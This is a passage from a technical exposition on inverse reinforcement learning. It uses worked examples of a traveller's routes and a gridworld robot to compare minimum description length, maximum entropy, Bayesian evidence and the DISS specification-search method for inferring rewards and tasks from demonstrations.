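| Quiet | 39.4 | 2.2 | 41.6 |
| Short and quiet | 33.9 | 4.3 | 38.2 |

The shortest account mentions only route length. (Giving each of the four sets of features a two-digit binary name adds 2 bits to every total and leaves the order unchanged.) Adding quiet would shorten the description of the trips by 0.6 bits but lengthen the description of the reward by 2.2 bits. With 200 trips in the same proportions, the saving is 5.8 bits and the added length is 3.8 bits, so the shortest account includes quiet. The switch happens at about 120 trips. The Bayesian evidence, with a uniform prior on the share of quiet trips, gave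 the same results.

These totals assume softmax choice from an even baseline. If a traveller without preferences would instead follow the navigation app and take quiet routes 80 per cent of the time, the reward based only on length takes a total of 39.0 bits. The reward with both features still takes 38.2 bits, now with a negative weight on quiet, and gives the shortest description.

A different planner changes the result again. Suppose the traveller has one favourite route and chooses evenly among the other three when straying from it. Naming the short, quiet route as the favourite takes 2 bits, stating the rate of straying takes 2.2, and encoding the trips takes 35.8. The total is 40.0 bits, so naming a favourite saves nothing over listing the route of each trip in two bits.

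### Normalised maximum likelihood

The formula ½ log₂ n leaves out a constant, and constants matter when quiet loses by only 1.6 bits. The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code, which Shtarkov described in 1987 and Rissanen adopted in 1996, settles the constant without stating the weights at all. It starts from regret, the number of bits by which a code's description of a record exceeds the length under the weights that fit that record best. Nobody can achieve zero regret on every record, because the best-fitting weights differ from record to record and the resulting probabilities add up to more than 1. For quiet and loud over 20 trips they add up to 6.29. Dividing by the sum turns them into a proper distribution:

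P_nml(D) = P(D | ŵ(D)) / Σ_D′ P(D′ | ŵ(D′))

Here ŵ(D) stands for the weights that fit D best, and the sum runs over all possible records of the same length. The regret is now log₂ 6.29 = 2.65 bits whatever the traveller does. Any other distribution gives some record a lower probability than this one does, so its regret on that record exceeds 2.65 bits. The NML code therefore has the smallest possible worst-case regret.

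Grünwald and Roos (2020), in *Minimum description length revisited*, write the sum for a choice between two options as

Σ_k C(n, k) (k/n)^k (1 − k/n)^(n−k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k quiet trips among n. In the four-route model the sums for length and noise multiply, so each weight adds 2.65 bits. The totals become 40.0 with no features, 37.1 with short, 42.1 with quiet and 39.2 with both. Quiet now loses by 2.1 bits instead of 1.6. At 200 trips its penalty is 4.2 bits against a saving of 5.8, and it returns as before, though the change comes at about 135 trips rather than 120. (Grünwald's tutorial has a slip here. It gives the constant to add to ½ log₂ n as −2.67 bits, which would make the penalty negative at 20 trips. The correct figure for large n is +0.33.)

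The two penalties treat useless weights differently. If every route crosses the same toll bridge, the simple penalty adds 2.2 bits for a weight on the toll because it counts weights, whereas the NML penalty adds nothing because the weight does not let the model fit any additional records. The NML penalty is roughly the logarithm of the number of travellers in the model whom we could tell apart from n trips. Ruling out a dislike of quiet in advance reduces that number and lowers the penalty for the quiet weight from 2.65 to 1.9 bits.

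NML removes the choice of precision, but we must still choose the features and the behaviour model, and know the number of trips. It is also hard to compute for MDPs with many steps, because each term of the sum is the best fit to a different possible record. An exact calculation would have to solve an IRL problem for every record the demonstrator might have produced. For models with unbounded outcomes, the sum is often infinite. In that case, Grünwald and Roos multiply each likelihood by a "luckiness function" of the weights, which favours the values for which we hope to get short descriptions. We have to choose this function, as we would a prior.

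### The shortest program

The third form of MDL is meant to avoid these choices by allowing every regularity that a computer can express. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. In this ideal version of MDL, we only have to choose a general-purpose programming language, because the program can contain its own features, precision and planner. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every record, so the ideal version serves as a standard for practical methods, which use more restricted codes.

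Leaving the planner free helps in some ways but also admits absurd explanations of behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's policy perfectly and looks for the pair of planner and reward with the shortest description that produces it. Applying a planner to a reward is a simple operation, so no such pair can have a much shorter description than the policy. Some absurd pairs come close to that limit. In one, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner produces the policy whatever the reward is. In another, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and the planner chooses the action with the largest immediate reward.

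A planner-reward pair that matches our own judgement of what the person wants and where they go wrong contains more information than the policy does, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer. Whatever its length, reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner minimise instead of maximise adds only a few bits. A shortest-program rule would then give almost no basis for choosing between a reward and its opposite. They argue for these claims assuming a "reasonable" programming language, but do not prove them for every language.

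### Does the language choose the reward?

A reward that is short in one language can be long in another. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that one could invent a language in which the true planner and reward have the code 0 and every other pair has an enormously long code. Nobody would seriously propose that language, but description lengths can also differ between ordinary languages.

Call a route "matched" if it is short and quiet or long and loud. This sounds contrived, but for someone who had grown up with "matched" it would be "quiet" that needed a definition: matched if the route is short, unmatched if it is long. Of the traveller's 20 trips, 12 were matched, exactly as many as were quiet. At 200 trips in the same proportions, three languages with two words each lead to three different rewards:

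| Words in the language | Total bits at 200 trips | Preferred long route |
|---|---|---|
| Short; quiet | 346.2 | Quiet |
| Short; matched | 346.2 | Loud |
| Short; short-and-quiet | 344.7 | Neither |

In each language, the two-word reward takes fewer bits than the 348.2 needed for one that mentions only length. Under all of these two-word rewards, the traveller prefers the quiet route when it is short. The rewards differ on the long routes because the long trips split evenly, and the preference for quiet extends to them differently in each language.

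The usual reply is the invariance theorem. A program in one general-purpose language can run in another if we first supply an interpreter, so the lengths of the shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most a constant, however long the record is. Grünwald states the theorem and adds that it gives little guidance for small samples, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that the constant can be arbitrarily large. In the four-route example, 1.6 bits separate the best reward from the next one. If one language gives "length only" a code word of three digits and "length and noise" a code word of one, the totals are 39.6 and 39.2, so after 20 trips the inferred reward again includes a preference for quiet.

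More data helps only if the rival rewards predict different behaviour. Suppose the traveller's long-run shares are 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08, which makes "quiet" the right word. Someone whose language has only "short" and "matched" needs an extra 0.0186 bits per trip. If defining "quiet" takes 20 bits, the definition saves more bits than it uses after about 1,070 trips. If it takes a 100-character interpreter, at 8 bits per character, this takes about 43,000 trips, or more than 115 years of daily travel. But if the long trips continue to split evenly, "matched" predicts them as well as "quiet", however many trips are observed. The theorem gives only an upper limit on how far the description lengths can differ, so the difference may be much smaller than the interpreter, but the shortest descriptions can still contain different rewards.

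The same applies to rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping. The driver who scores the legs by the bridge at −4 and −2 makes the same trips as the driver who scores them at +6 and −12, so L(D | R) is always the same for both rewards and only L(R) can distinguish them. The first reward has the shorter description in a language that writes larger numbers with more digits, but the second does if the language states scores relative to a potential of 10 at the bridge.

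Grünwald answers the charge of arbitrariness by correctly pointing out that NML's penalty does not depend on how we label the weights. This makes the choice of features less arbitrary. But the NML code assigns a length to a set of predictions, so two languages that can express the same predictions get the same length, and the code cannot distinguish between shaped rewards. A two-part code can choose among them, but the language used to describe the rewards determines which one it chooses.

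Rissanen's view of his own principle makes this easier to accept. In his foreword to Grünwald's *The Minimum Description Length Principle* (2007), he wrote that the objective is to find a good explanation of the data, not to estimate a "true" mechanism behind them. Grünwald similarly defends preferring simple models as a sensible strategy for small samples, whether or not simple models are more likely to be true. This is a good defence if we want to predict the traveller's next trips, since the three rewards in the table make similar predictions. It is weaker if we want to choose a route for the traveller on a morning when only the long routes are open.

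Changing the language can also be a real improvement. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a simple reward with hard constraints often represents behaviour more succinctly than a reward alone. They start from a known reward and look for the constraints that most increase the likelihood of the demonstrations under the maximum entropy model. For the traveller who took a short route on all 20 mornings, the code with three possible shares needs 6.8 bits to encode both a preference for short routes and the 20 choices. A language that can forbid short, long, quiet or loud routes needs 2 bits to encode "never long", and the choices between short and long then need no further bits.

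### Sparsity penalties and feature selection

When there are many candidate features, naming the ones in use becomes a substantial part of the description. Grünwald and Roos describe a natural code for this. It states first how many of the m candidates are in use and then which ones, and so k features take

log₂(m + 1) + log₂ C(m, k)

bits. With two candidates, a reward with one feature takes 2.6 bits to name and a reward with both takes 1.6, so the lead of "short" over "short and quiet" shrinks from 1.6 bits to 0.6. With eleven candidates, naming the first feature costs 3.5 bits more than saying that there are none. Together with the 2.2 bits for its weight, this exceeds the 5.6 bits that "short" saves. Even the taste for short routes then drops out of the reward after 20 trips. That is severe, but a long enough list of candidates will usually contain a feature that fits by chance.

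Searching through all subsets of a long list of features is slow, so many people use an L1 penalty instead, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. It sets many weights to exactly zero, as a short code would. Grünwald and Roos count it as a form of MDL, with a luckiness function that falls exponentially as the weights grow. However, the L1 penalty depends on the size of each weight, whereas a code that names features uses bits to include a weight at all. The tolerance of 0.1 that removed quiet from the maximum-entropy reward corresponds to an L1 penalty of 2.9 bits per unit of weight, so a weight of 0.1 would add only 0.3 bits.

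L1 also shrinks the weights it keeps. If the tolerance falls in proportion to 1/√n, as standard errors do, L1 gives quiet a weight of 0.28 at 200 trips, although 0.41 fits the traveller's choices best. The two-part code either gives quiet a weight close to 0.41 or leaves it out. L1 depends on units as well. If we measure length in metres instead of kilometres, the weight on length becomes a thousand times smaller, so L1 barely penalises it, although the predictions are the same.

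A small weight can even hide a great deal of information. A weight near 0.41, written to enough decimal places, could contain the whole record in its digits. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) gives this kind of "information smuggling" as a reason to prefer a true code length over the standard penalties, since a true code length counts all the information in a network. The same reason applies when the network is a reward function.

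Most methods for selecting features in IRL do not use code lengths. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) takes all first- and second-order polynomials of the state as candidate features. Matching the averages of these features amounts to matching the mean and covariance of the states. The method estimates the probability of each demonstrated trajectory and uses an F-statistic to rank the features by how strongly they are related to the logarithm of that probability. It then fits weights to the best features by maximum entropy IRL.

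They tested the method on three simulated control tasks. In CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, the policy trained on the selected features scored 455 out of 500, against 115 with all the candidate features and 93 with features chosen by hand. On the other two tasks, the selected features did about as well as the full set. So a reward with fewer features can work much better than one with more, though the experiments do not show whether minimising code length would lead to the same number of features.

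The F-statistic also considers each feature separately. If the quiet streets are always the tree-lined ones, both features rank equally high, and the ranking gives no reason to keep only one. In a two-part code, the second feature saves no bits once the first is in the reward, so it is left out. For a choice like quiet against loud, the code adds ½ log₂ n bits per weight, which admits a feature when its average is at least about √(ln n) standard errors from what the reward without it predicts. That threshold is 1.7 standard errors at 20 trips, 2.3 at 200 and 3.1 at 20,000, whereas a fixed significance level requires the same number at every sample size. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a flat 1.4 bits per weight and would admit quiet after about 50 trips. Grünwald and Roos explain that AIC tends to give better predictions but can keep choosing too large a model however much data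 arrives, while MDL settles on the smallest correct one.

The simplest code for a neural network lists every parameter at a fixed number of bits, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) suggests. At 16 bits each, the 360 million parameters of the Google Maps reward would take 5.8 billion bits, or about 52 for each of the 110 million trips. Including the reward would shorten the total description only if it shortened the description of an average trip by more than that. A code that exploits patterns among the parameters might need far fewer bits. The formula ½ log₂ n is unreliable here because it holds only when there are many more observations than parameters.

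## Where entropy and description length coincide, and how they can be combined

In the four-route example, maximum entropy already determines part of the description length. With weights on both short and quiet, the two-part code used 33.9 bits for the traveller's 20 trips, which is 20 times 1.693 bits, the highest entropy that the two averages allow. Pandey and Dukkipati (2012), in *Minimum Description Length Principle for Maximum Entropy Model Selection*, prove that n observations always take n times the maximum entropy under the best-fitting weights. This is because the code length depends on the observations only through the averages that the weights match.

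*Maximum entropy as a special case of the minimum description length criterion* (Feder, 1986) had already shown a stronger result, that maximising entropy under constraints is identical to minimising the code length for all the independent samples whose frequencies satisfy those constraints.

### One code for all the records that fit

Suppose the reader of a message already knows that 16 of the 20 trips were short and 12 were quiet. There are 4,845 ways to place the short trips in the record and 125,970 ways to place the quiet ones, so about 610 million records fit both counts. Averaged over all of these records, the short, quiet route has a 0.48 share of the trips and the other three routes have shares of 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08, which are the maximum-entropy probabilities.

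If a code uses the same code word for a route on every trip, its average length over the 610 million records depends only on those average shares, so the code matched to the maximum-entropy probabilities has the smallest average. That code also takes exactly 33.9 bits on every record that fits, because its total depends only on the numbers of short and quiet trips. Any other code of this kind has a higher average and must therefore exceed 33.9 bits on at least one record, so the maximum-entropy code is also the best in the worst case. Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax entropy*, derive the result about averages for arbitrary features, where it holds in the limit of many observations.

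The argument assumes that the reader knows the two averages in advance, so the message need not include them, and that the record matches them exactly. It also assumes that the code must serve every record that fits those averages, not only the one that occurred. A code suited to the traveller's actual shares would encode the actual record in 33.7 bits, but it would do worse on others.

Finally, the code has to treat every trip alike. Otherwise, we could number the 610 million records and send the number, which takes only 29.2 bits. *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (Grünwald, 2008) shows that with k constraints, the maximum-entropy code uses about (k/2) log₂ n bits more than this numbering, plus a constant. The excess is 4.7 bits for 20 trips and about 8 for 200, so it falls from 0.23 bits per trip to 0.04.

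Numbering the records works only if we know how many trips there will be. Grünwald proves that if we don't, the maximum-entropy code has the smallest worst-case length per trip. Another code may still have a shorter total length. It can state the number of trips, which takes about log₂ n bits, and then number the records, which saves (k/2) log₂ n bits. With three or more constraints, the saving is larger than the added length, and some code is shorter than the maximum-entropy code on every sufficiently long record that fits the constraints. With one or two constraints, no code can do this. So no such code exists if we constrain only the averages of short and quiet, but one does if we also constrain the average of "short and quiet".

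Counting records also explains one of Jaynes's justifications for maximum entropy. About three-quarters of the 610 million records contain 9 or 10 trips on the short, quiet route. With 2,000 trips in the same proportions, about 98 per cent of the records give that route a share between 0.47 and 0.49. If all records that fit are equally likely, almost any record will therefore be close to the maximum-entropy distribution. Jaynes required the constraints to include everything that affects the outcome. A traveller who likes quiet only on short routes can match both averages and still produce records that are rare in this count.

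### The code-length game

Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, put the worst case in the form of a game, following Topsøe. It is the log-loss game again, with code length as the loss: a coder chooses a code for one trip, and an adversary chooses the distribution of routes from a known set Γ. If the adversary has to move first, the coder can fit the code to the adversary's distribution, and the expected length is then the entropy of that distribution. The adversary's best choice is the distribution with maximum entropy. Grünwald and Dawid show that the coder does just as well when moving first:

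max over P in Γ of min over codes of E_P[length] = min over codes of max over P in Γ of E_P[length]

The maximum-entropy code achieves the right-hand side. With fixed feature averages, the reason is the same as for the guarantee on log loss.

The equality requires Γ to be closed and convex, where convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set also belongs to it. Fixing averages gives such a set, but other kinds of knowledge may not. Suppose we know that a traveller takes quiet routes either 80 or 20 per cent of the time, but not which. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.72 bits. A code fitted to one of them averages 1.92 bits a trip if the other is true, while a code that uses one binary digit for each trip always takes 1 bit. This second code has the lowest worst-case average length, but it corresponds to an even split, which is not in Γ.

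Grünwald and Dawid deliberately take no position on whether anyone should maximise entropy. They point out that guarding against the worst case has its own problems, and that the conflict between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating remains. They also show that other loss functions lead to other kinds of entropy. Shannon's entropy suits an observer who wants to compress or predict trips under log loss, but the coding argument alone gives no guarantee to an observer who has to choose a route for the traveller, because that choice involves a different loss.

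### Letting code length choose the features

Feder's result takes the constraints as given. Rissanen's *Stochastic Complexity and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (1988) outlines a generalisation in which the shortest code length also determines which constraints to use and how many.

For a fixed number of features, the best set is the one whose maximum-entropy distribution has the lowest entropy. Researchers call this rule minimax entropy. If the traveller's reward can have only one feature, the maximum entropy is 1.72 bits a trip with "short" and 1.97 with "quiet", so we should choose "short". Carcamo and colleagues derive the rule from description length. They suggest adding features one at a time when there are too many sets to compare, although this can miss the best set.

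But each added constraint either lowers the maximum entropy or leaves it unchanged, so the rule never favours a smaller set of features over a larger one that contains it. With "short", "quiet" and "short and quiet", the 20 trips take 33.7 bits, the fewest for any of the sets. Pandey and Dukkipati show that normalised maximum likelihood reduces to minimax entropy if we assume that all the feature sets have the same complexity. If we include the differences in complexity, we have a reason to stop adding features. The third feature shortens the description of the trips by only 0.15 bits, while describing its weight takes 2.2 bits.

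We can also directly count the bits needed to state the averages. *Description length of canonical and microcanonical models* (2023) gives the total description length for models whose constraints hold exactly. It is the logarithm of the number of records that satisfy the constraints plus the logarithm of the number of values the constraints could have taken. The numbers of short and quiet trips could each be anything from 0 to 20. Stating both takes 8.8 bits, and picking out one of the 610 million records takes 29.2, for a total of 38.0. If we state only the number of short trips, the total is 36.6 bits. Including quiet therefore adds 1.3 bits, which corresponds to odds of 2.5 to 1 against including it.

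The Bayesian evidence gave the same odds because it rests on the same assumptions as the code. A uniform prior on the share of quiet trips makes all counts from 0 to 20 equally probable, and all records with the same count equally probable. Here the Occam factor and the code length needed to state the constraints describe the same calculation, though they differ under other priors or codes.

Given the features, maximum entropy and the behaviour part of a two-part code give the same probabilities and hence the same weights. But description length also includes the bits needed to describe the features, while maximum entropy has no penalty for them.

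### Actions and outcomes in separate codes

In a demonstration of several steps, the actions come from the demonstrator and the outcomes come partly from chance. The probability of the whole is the product of the policy's probabilities and the transition probabilities, so its code length is a sum:

−Σ log₂ π(a_t | s_t) − Σ log₂ T(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

The second part doesn't depend on the reward. If the wind pushes a robot off course once in 32 steps, recording a push takes 5 bits whatever the robot was trying to do, so these bits cancel when we compare rewards. The maximum causal entropy policy minimises the worst-case expected length of the first part, by Ziebart and his co-authors' result on log loss.

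Pandey and Dukkipati use a similar separation for classification. The sender and the receiver both have the inputs, and the sender transmits only the labels. In their example, the labels are the leukaemia types of 38 patients, which take 25.0 nats to send without further information but only 8.35 if the receiver can use measurements of the most informative gene. Naming that gene among the 7,129 candidates would take another 8.9 nats, which still keeps the total below 25.0. With demonstrations, the receiver learns the states one at a time, so the code for an action can use only the states up to that point.

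The 2008 formula for path entropy breaks this separation. In the example of a sure reward against a fair gamble, it gave the gamble an 88 per cent chance of winning. The corresponding code uses 0.2 bits for a win and 3.1 for a loss, although each outcome of a fair gamble should take 1 bit.

Feder's counting argument does not apply exactly here, because chance affects the feature totals in a small set of demonstrations. The game still applies if the transition probabilities are known and the constraints are on expected feature totals.

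### Inferring tasks that depend on history

Many rules depend on what has happened before. For example, a robot that has stepped in water may have to dry off before it recharges, and no weight on the current tile can express this. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, instead infer a specification, the set of trajectories that count as performing the task. A trajectory in the set earns a reward of λ and any other earns nothing, so success is the only feature. They choose λ, which acts as a rationality coefficient, so that the policy succeeds at a given rate.

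The soft Bellman equations then apply to whole histories, of which there are exponentially many. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use a binary decision diagram to merge histories that leave the same possibilities open. The diagram's size grows at most linearly with episode length.

They tested the method in an 8 by 8 grid where the robot had a 1 in 32 chance of slipping to the left on each move. Six demonstrations showed a task with three rules: reach a recharge tile within ten steps, avoid lava, and after stepping in water, visit a drying tile before recharging. One demonstration failed because the robot kept slipping, but it was not labelled as a failure. Eight candidate specifications were scored by their log-likelihood relative to that of random behaviour. The true task scored highest, at 27 nats, followed by a specification that left out the lava rule, at 15. The lava rule alone scored −22,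 and adding it to other rules raised the score only when they included the drying rule.

A second test shows why the entropy has to be causal. It used a single failed demonstration, in which the wind had pushed the robot off its intended path. The causal model made the true task more than three times as likely as "avoid lava", "reach a recharge tile" or no task. An earlier non-causal model ranked the true task last, below random behaviour, because it discounted the possibility of slipping.

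These scores measure only how well a specification predicts the demonstrations, so a specification that accepted only the recorded trajectories might score even higher. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia recognised the danger of overfitting and left open how to set prior probabilities and how to decide which specifications to try.

### Demonstration Informed Specification Search

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) addresses both problems with a method called DISS. It represents a task as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a small number of states that reads the colours of the tiles in order and changes state according to fixed rules. The robot succeeds if the automaton ends in an accepting state. The states keep track of information the task depends on, such as whether the robot is wet.

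DISS looks for the automaton with the lowest energy:

U(task) = size(task) + θ × surprise(task)

The size is the number of bits needed to write down the automaton, most of them for its transitions between states. The surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the demonstrations' probability under the maximum causal entropy policy for that task. The energy is therefore a two-part code with an adjustable weight θ, and maximum causal entropy provides the behaviour model that description length lacks.

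The main example is again an 8 by 8 grid, where wind pushes the robot down once in 32 moves. The robot tries to move left, slips into water, goes to a drying tile and then heads downward. An observer who knew only that the robot must avoid lava and reach a recharge tile would wonder why it didn't go straight to the recharge tile. The detour makes sense if the task forbids recharging while wet.

DISS automates this reasoning. It starts without any labelled examples and repeats the following steps:

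1. It samples an automaton consistent with the labels conjectured so far, favouring small ones.
2. It computes the maximum causal entropy policy for that automaton and looks for points where the policy would probably have departed from the demonstration.
3. It samples a trajectory that departs there and reverses its label. If the direct path to the recharge tile counted as a success, DISS now marks it as a failure.

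The next automaton has to respect the new label. To choose the point of departure, DISS uses the gradient of the surprise with respect to the value V_k of departing at point k:

Σ (number of times the demonstrator took the action) × (p_before − p_after)

The sum runs over the demonstrator's actions, and p_before and p_after are the policy's probabilities of departing at k just before and just after each action. A positive gradient means that departures at k are too attractive, so DISS turns a successful departure into a failure, and it makes the opposite change when the gradient is negative. Simulated annealing, a form of random search, sometimes accepts a worse automaton to avoid getting stuck. Every ten iterations, the search returns to one of the best automata found so far.

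Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran two experiments with this task. In the first, which they call monolithic, DISS received two complete demonstrations, one of them a direct path to the recharge tile, and could choose any automaton over the tile colours. In the incremental experiment, it received only the unfinished demonstration with the detour, plus the information that the task included recharging and avoiding lava. In both, θ was 1, the rationality coefficient was 10 and the planning horizon was 15 steps.

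They compared DISS with two baselines that stood in for earlier methods. One listed automata in order of size, and the other was DISS with the points of departure chosen at random. DISS found automata with lower energy in far fewer iterations than either. In the incremental experiment it needed fewer than six iterations to find a probable automaton. In the monolithic one the energy fell sharply at 15 iterations, when DISS discovered a dead-end state from which the task could no longer succeed. The differences in total run time were smaller:

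| Experiment | DISS | Random departures | Listing by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 542 s | 764 s | 617 s |
| Incremental | 353 s | 464 s | 820 s |

Computing a policy for each new automaton took most of the time. The comparison uses iterations because DISS often returned to automata it had already tried, while the baselines explored more distinct ones.

In both experiments the most probable automaton included the rule about drying off, but neither automaton was entirely correct. They differed from the true task mainly in what they accepted after the robot visited a certain kind of tile. Within 15 steps on this grid, the right and wrong versions led to practically the same behaviour, and many of the automata had exactly the same energy. A better search would not remove these errors, because the demonstrations contained no evidence against them.

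The results come from one small grid and one true task. Two simplifications also helped DISS. They removed plain white tiles from the labelled examples and treated a run of tiles of one colour as a single tile, which biases the search towards automata that don't count steps. The baseline with random departures had needed these simplifications, and all the results for DISS include them.

DISS also inherits a problem from maximum entropy, which is that it assumes no two actions in a state are interchangeable. If the demonstrator's action has a duplicate, DISS treats the duplicate as a departure from the demonstration, and may then mark a successful demonstration as a failure. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose treating all actions as equivalent at first, and separating two actions only when some task considered during the search gives them different values. The same idea would have kept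 the two sides of the small park from counting as separate routes.

### When a detour becomes a rule

The wind's push into the water adds the same amount to the surprise under every task, so it does not help to decide whether there is a rule about drying off. The decision depends on what the robot did next. DISS includes the rule if

θ × (reduction in surprise) > (increase in size)

The reduction is easiest to explain without the wind, because the policy then gives every successful trajectory the same probability. Without the rule, the detour is one of many ways to reach the recharge tile, and the robot took it by chance. Adding the rule leaves far fewer successful trajectories, so each becomes more probable. If it leaves one in 20, the surprise of a demonstration that obeys the rule falls by roughly ln 20, or 3 nats.

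Suppose that writing the rule into the automaton takes 6 more digits. The same single demonstration can then support different conclusions:

| θ | Reduction in surprise needed | Share of successful trajectories the rule may leave |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 nats | About 1 in 20 |
| 1 | 6 nats | About 1 in 400 |
| 0.5 | 12 nats | None is small enough |

The last row follows from the rationality coefficient. With λ = 10, success makes a trajectory at most e¹⁰ times as probable as it would be under random behaviour, so one demonstration cannot reduce the surprise by more than 10 nats. An observer who sets θ to 0.5 will therefore attribute the detour to chance, however strict the rule is. If there were a second demonstration with a similar detour, each would need to reduce the surprise by only half as much, and the observer could again infer the rule.

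Doubling θ has the same effect as seeing every demonstration twice. A high value therefore treats the data as if there were more of it, while a low value discounts it, which may make sense if the demonstrations are not independent. In an ordinary two-part code, both parts are measured in the same unit, which fixes θ. DISS measures size in bits and surprise in nats, and a nat is 1.44 bits, so such a code would require θ = 1.44. By using θ = 1, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues required somewhat more evidence for each rule than that code would. They did not vary θ, so their experiments do not show how close the drying rule came to being left out.

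## What each principle counts as noise and what as intent

In DISS, the number θ determines whether a detour is treated as chance or as a rule. The four principles also separate what the demonstrator wanted from what merely happened, but through assumptions about the demonstrator, which are easier to overlook than an adjustable number.

### Where each principle draws the line

Maximum causal entropy treats the averages of the chosen features as intent and assumes the rest of the behaviour is as random as those averages allow. An action whose value is Δ below the best action's is e^(−Δ) times as likely, so a mistake that loses 1 unit of value is 37 per cent as likely as the best action, and one that loses 5 units is less than 1 per cent as likely. A demonstrator who regularly makes a mistake that loses a lot of value fits this model poorly, unless we change the reward so that the mistake loses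 little.

The formula does not explain why the demonstrator's choices vary. In the log-loss game, the probabilities are only a cautious forecast. In the economists' account, which Rawat and Rust describe, the traveller always takes the best option but seems to choose at random because the observer cannot see the passing tastes that affect the choice. If these tastes have an extreme-value distribution, the difference between two of them has a logistic distribution, so the traveller prefers option 1 to option 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))), which is softmax choice. On this account, the loud street was the better choice each of the eight times the traveller took it, so those trips were not mistakes.

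No number of trips can show whether the four-route traveller's loud trips were mistakes or responses to private tastes, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to help. Suppose an app makes the traveller, who has a weight of 0.41 on quiet, take a quiet street every morning. If the loud trips were mistakes, the average reward from quiet rises from 0.24 to 0.41. If they were responses to private tastes, the traveller can no longer act on those tastes. Choosing freely was worth ln(e^0.41 + 1) = 0.92 on the same scale, so the app makes the traveller worse off by 0.51.

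Bayesian IRL requires the observer to choose an error model, and Ramachandran and Amir's differs slightly from that of maximum causal entropy. Their demonstrator may make a mistake now but expects to make none later. Suppose drivers use three equally good paths equally often, and two of the paths begin with the same turn. Maximum causal entropy infers no preference among the paths, but Ramachandran and Amir's model has to give the shared turn an extra reward of ln 2, or about 0.69.

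The error model's rationality coefficient trades off against the scale of the reward, and using a single coefficient also means treating the demonstrator as equally careful about every feature. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) instead uses a high coefficient for features the robot has asked the person to attend to and a low one for the others. If our traveller has a coefficient of 1 for length but only 0.3 for noise, the weight on quiet becomes 1.35, almost as large as the weight on short. The trips determine only the product of each weight and its coefficient, so the coefficients must be set some other way. The paper tunes them on simulated human feedback.

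Minimum relative entropy treats the baseline as habit and only departures from it as intent, so the inferred reward omits any preference the baseline already contains. Minimum description length treats a pattern as noise unless encoding it shortens the total description. The traveller's preference for quiet therefore counts as noise after 20 trips and as intent after 200, even if the traveller has not changed. A mistake that somebody makes every morning is regular enough to encode, and it becomes part of the reward unless the description language can represent mistakes.

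### A traveller with a false belief

Another traveller takes the long route on 18 of 20 trips. She likes short routes about as much as the first traveller did, but she believes that roadworks close the short road on most mornings, when the works actually ended weeks ago. She has tried the short road twice and got through both times, which she puts down to luck.

An observer who assumes that she knows the road is open will conclude that she dislikes short routes. Maximum entropy and minimum relative entropy with an even baseline both give short a weight of ln(2/18) = −2.20. With a uniform prior on the share of short trips, the Bayesian evidence favours including this weight by 263 to 1. With the simple charge per weight, including it shortens the two-part code from 20 bits to 11.5. More trips of the same kind would only make the observer more confident.

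To include her belief in the model, let c be the probability she gives to the road being closed on any morning, and w her weight on short. Suppose that driving up to a closed road and turning back scores 4 less than taking the long route. Setting out on the short road is then worth (1 − c)w − 4c to her, compared with 0 for the long route. Her choices imply that this value is −2.20, so

w = (4c − 2.20) / (1 − c)

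| Believed chance of closure | Weight on short |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2.20 |
| 1/2 | −0.39 |
| 2/3 | +1.41 |
| 4/5 | +5.01 |

All four rows give her 20 trips exactly the same probability. As c approaches 1, her taste for short routes has less effect on what she does, and if she were certain that the road was closed, her trips would be no evidence of how much she would like to use it.

### What it takes to infer the belief

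All the rows also predict the same policy, so they have the same entropy, and the 20 trips alone give no reason to prefer one. Each principle needs additional information.

Under maximum causal entropy, the observer can replace the true transition probabilities in the soft Bellman equations with the traveller's beliefs. But the averages in the record are then the wrong ones to match. The record contains two short trips and no closures, whereas a traveller with c = 2/3 who sets out twice on the short road expects 0.67 short trips and 1.33 closures. The observer must match the averages she expected, which requires knowing what she believes.

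*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) estimates a person's beliefs from tasks whose rewards are already known. It keeps the maximum causal entropy model, fits the believed transitions to the person's behaviour in those tasks, and uses them to infer rewards in new ones. In the traveller's case, the observer could offer a prize that makes the short route worth 5. If she knew that the road was open, she would take the short route more than 99 per cent of the time, but with c = 2/3 she takes it only 27 per cent of the time. The observer can work out c from that frequency and then infer a weight of +1.41 from the original trips.

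Minimum relative entropy needs a baseline that shares the traveller's belief about the short road. Someone with her belief and her dislike of turning back, but no taste for short routes, would take the short road 6.5 per cent of the time. She takes it 10 per cent of the time, a departure of +0.47 in log-odds. This has the right sign but is only a third of 1.41, the strength of her taste for short routes, because she expects to get through only one time in three.

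A Bayesian observer needs a prior over beliefs as well as rewards. Wei and colleagues use a prior that favours accurate beliefs. It multiplies the probability of a belief by the probability of each recorded outcome under that belief, raised to a power λ. Only the two short trips reveal anything about the road here, so the prior is proportional to (1 − c)^(2λ). This prior can lead to different wrong answers, depending on λ and the prior on the weight. If the prior on the weight is flat, any positive λ makes c = 0 the most probable belief and −2.20 the most probable weight. If λ is zero and the prior on the weight peaks at zero, the most probable traveller has no preference for short routes and a c of 0.55.

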